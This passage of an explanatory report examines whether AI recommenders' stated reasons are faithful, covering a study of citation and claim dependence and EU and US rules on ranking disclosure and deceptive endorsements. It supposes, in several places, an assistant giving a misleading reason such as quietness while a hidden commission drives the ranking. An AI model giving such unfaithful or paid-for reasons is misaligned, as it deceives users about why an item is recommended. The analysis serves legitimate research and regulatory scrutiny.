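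Hou and colleagues tested whether a system's claims depended on the evidence it cited, and whether its recommendations depended on those claims. In the first test, they hid the cited purchase, then hid a similar uncited one instead, and compared how much less likely the claim became. In the second, they deleted the claim, kept the evidence and measured the change in an item's lead over its strongest competitor in a sample. The system passed the first test if hiding the cited purchase made the claim less likely than hiding the other one did, and the second if deleting the claim reduced the lead at all. A system with no such dependence would pass each test about half the time.

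| Data | Claim depends on cited evidence | Same test, without the special training | Item's lead depends on claim | Same test, without the special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 76.8% | 51.9% | 82.1% | 53.2% |
| Tools | 73.9% | 51.1% | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| Yelp | 67.4% | 50.9% | 72.6% | 51.8% |

The results without the special training are perhaps the most useful part of the study. Without it, the model still wrote tidy claims with citations, and the second pass received those claims as part of its input, but they passed the two tests barely more often than chance. A developer who adds citations to an assistant's reasons therefore can't assume that either link exists. The special training rewards the model for passing these tests, so higher scores are expected, but the improvement is still large.

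A claim passes if deleting it reduces the recommended item's lead even slightly, so a pass doesn't mean that the claim decided the recommendation. Hou and colleagues defend this by pointing out that several claims often support the same item. But their training proofs averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 claims, so there was usually just one claim, and they could have checked whether deleting it changed the recommendation.

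A bigger problem is that the test follows the item the user went on to choose, which is often not the one the system would show. In the accuracy tests, that item made the system's top ten for only 4% to 7% of users. The results are therefore good evidence that claims affect the model's scores, but weak evidence that the reason a customer sees explains why the system recommended the product.

The paper also proves an upper limit on how often each link fails. Let Δ be the measured effect, so that a failure means Δ ≤ 0. The training penalty is ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is at least ln 2 for every failure, so:

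share of failures ≤ average penalty / ln 2

For the link between evidence and claims in groceries, the proven upper limit on the failure rate is 96.8%, while the measured rate is 23.2%. The proof is correct, but a limit that high gives almost no assurance, so the measurements matter more.

Even with these checks, PROVE-REC beat the best competing system by 2% to 7% on every accuracy measure. A recommendation took about 313 milliseconds instead of 65, but only 63 if the system could reuse a stored proof. In principle, a developer could combine this design with training on accurate self-reports, but neither method would reveal a commission that the ranking software applies afterwards.

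### What the law requires

Some of the main EU and US rules on recommendations and endorsements require a general description of how items are ranked, and some require services to disclose payments. None requires a faithful reason for every recommendation, but general bans on deception can apply if a service gives a false reason.

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main rule on recommender systems. Online platforms must describe the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, platforms must explain why the service suggests certain information, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. As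 Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the duty isn't limited to very large platforms, though the Act exempts small businesses.

If Article 27 covers the hotel site, the site could comply by stating in its terms, "We rank hotels mainly by location, then by reviews and commission", and explaining why it puts those factors in that order. It wouldn't have to show a reason next to the Bristol. Still, a tester could compare the terms with any reasons the site gives for individual hotels, and would have reason to doubt "because it is quiet" if the terms never mention noise.

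The Act comes closer to requiring individual reasons for ads. Article 26 requires platforms to let each user see that an item is an ad, who paid for it and the main parameters that determined who sees it. This disclosure covers the targeting, but not everything that led the platform to show one ad rather than another.

It is unclear how much of this applies to assistants. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Act on August 31, 2026, and has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. But Articles 26 and 27 refer to online platforms, not search engines. Article 38 does require very large search engines to offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling the user.

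Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether the chat function will get its own designation, but they argue that OpenAI may have to assess its risks as a "related system". OpenAI, which began extending its ads across Europe shortly before the designation, must also publish a repository of them. Researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks. That access could be more useful for testing the reasons ChatGPT gives for its recommendations than another general description of how it ranks results.

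The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law, has separate rules on ranking. Since 2022, a site where consumers search for products from different sellers has had to explain the main parameters of its ranking and their relative importance. This duty excludes online search engines, so it might not cover ChatGPT's search function. Another rule, which does cover search engines, requires search results to clearly disclose ads and payments for a higher ranking. A higher commission can count as such a payment if it specifically leads to a better position, so the hotel site would probably have to disclose the Bristol's commission. A parallel EU regulation also requires platforms to explain their rankings, but the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that it protects the businesses they rank, not consumers.

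The directive also bans misleading actions and omissions in general. The statement "We recommend the Bristol because it is quiet" could break that ban if it deceives consumers about the recommendation and is likely to change what they book. A court would have to judge the effect on an average consumer, so a harmless simplification should not break the ban.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the directive behind these consumer rules with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would keep the directive's substance and add nearly twenty specific obligations. The proposal isn't law yet, and Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its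 Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Commission's Endorsement Guides explain how the ban applies to recommendations. An endorser must disclose a connection to the seller, such as a payment, if people wouldn't expect the connection and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The Guides don't require an endorser to list everything else that influenced the recommendation, or to give any reason for it.

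A 2023 revision extended the definition of an endorser to anything that appears to be a person, group or institution. An assistant that says "I'd choose the Bristol" because the hotel paid for the recommendation may well fit that definition. If it doesn't, the general ban still applies. In 2020, the Commission settled a case accusing LendEDU, a comparison site for financial products, of selling places in rankings it advertised as unbiased. An operator that sold its assistant's recommendations and presented them as independent would face much the same accusation, whatever reasons the assistant gave.
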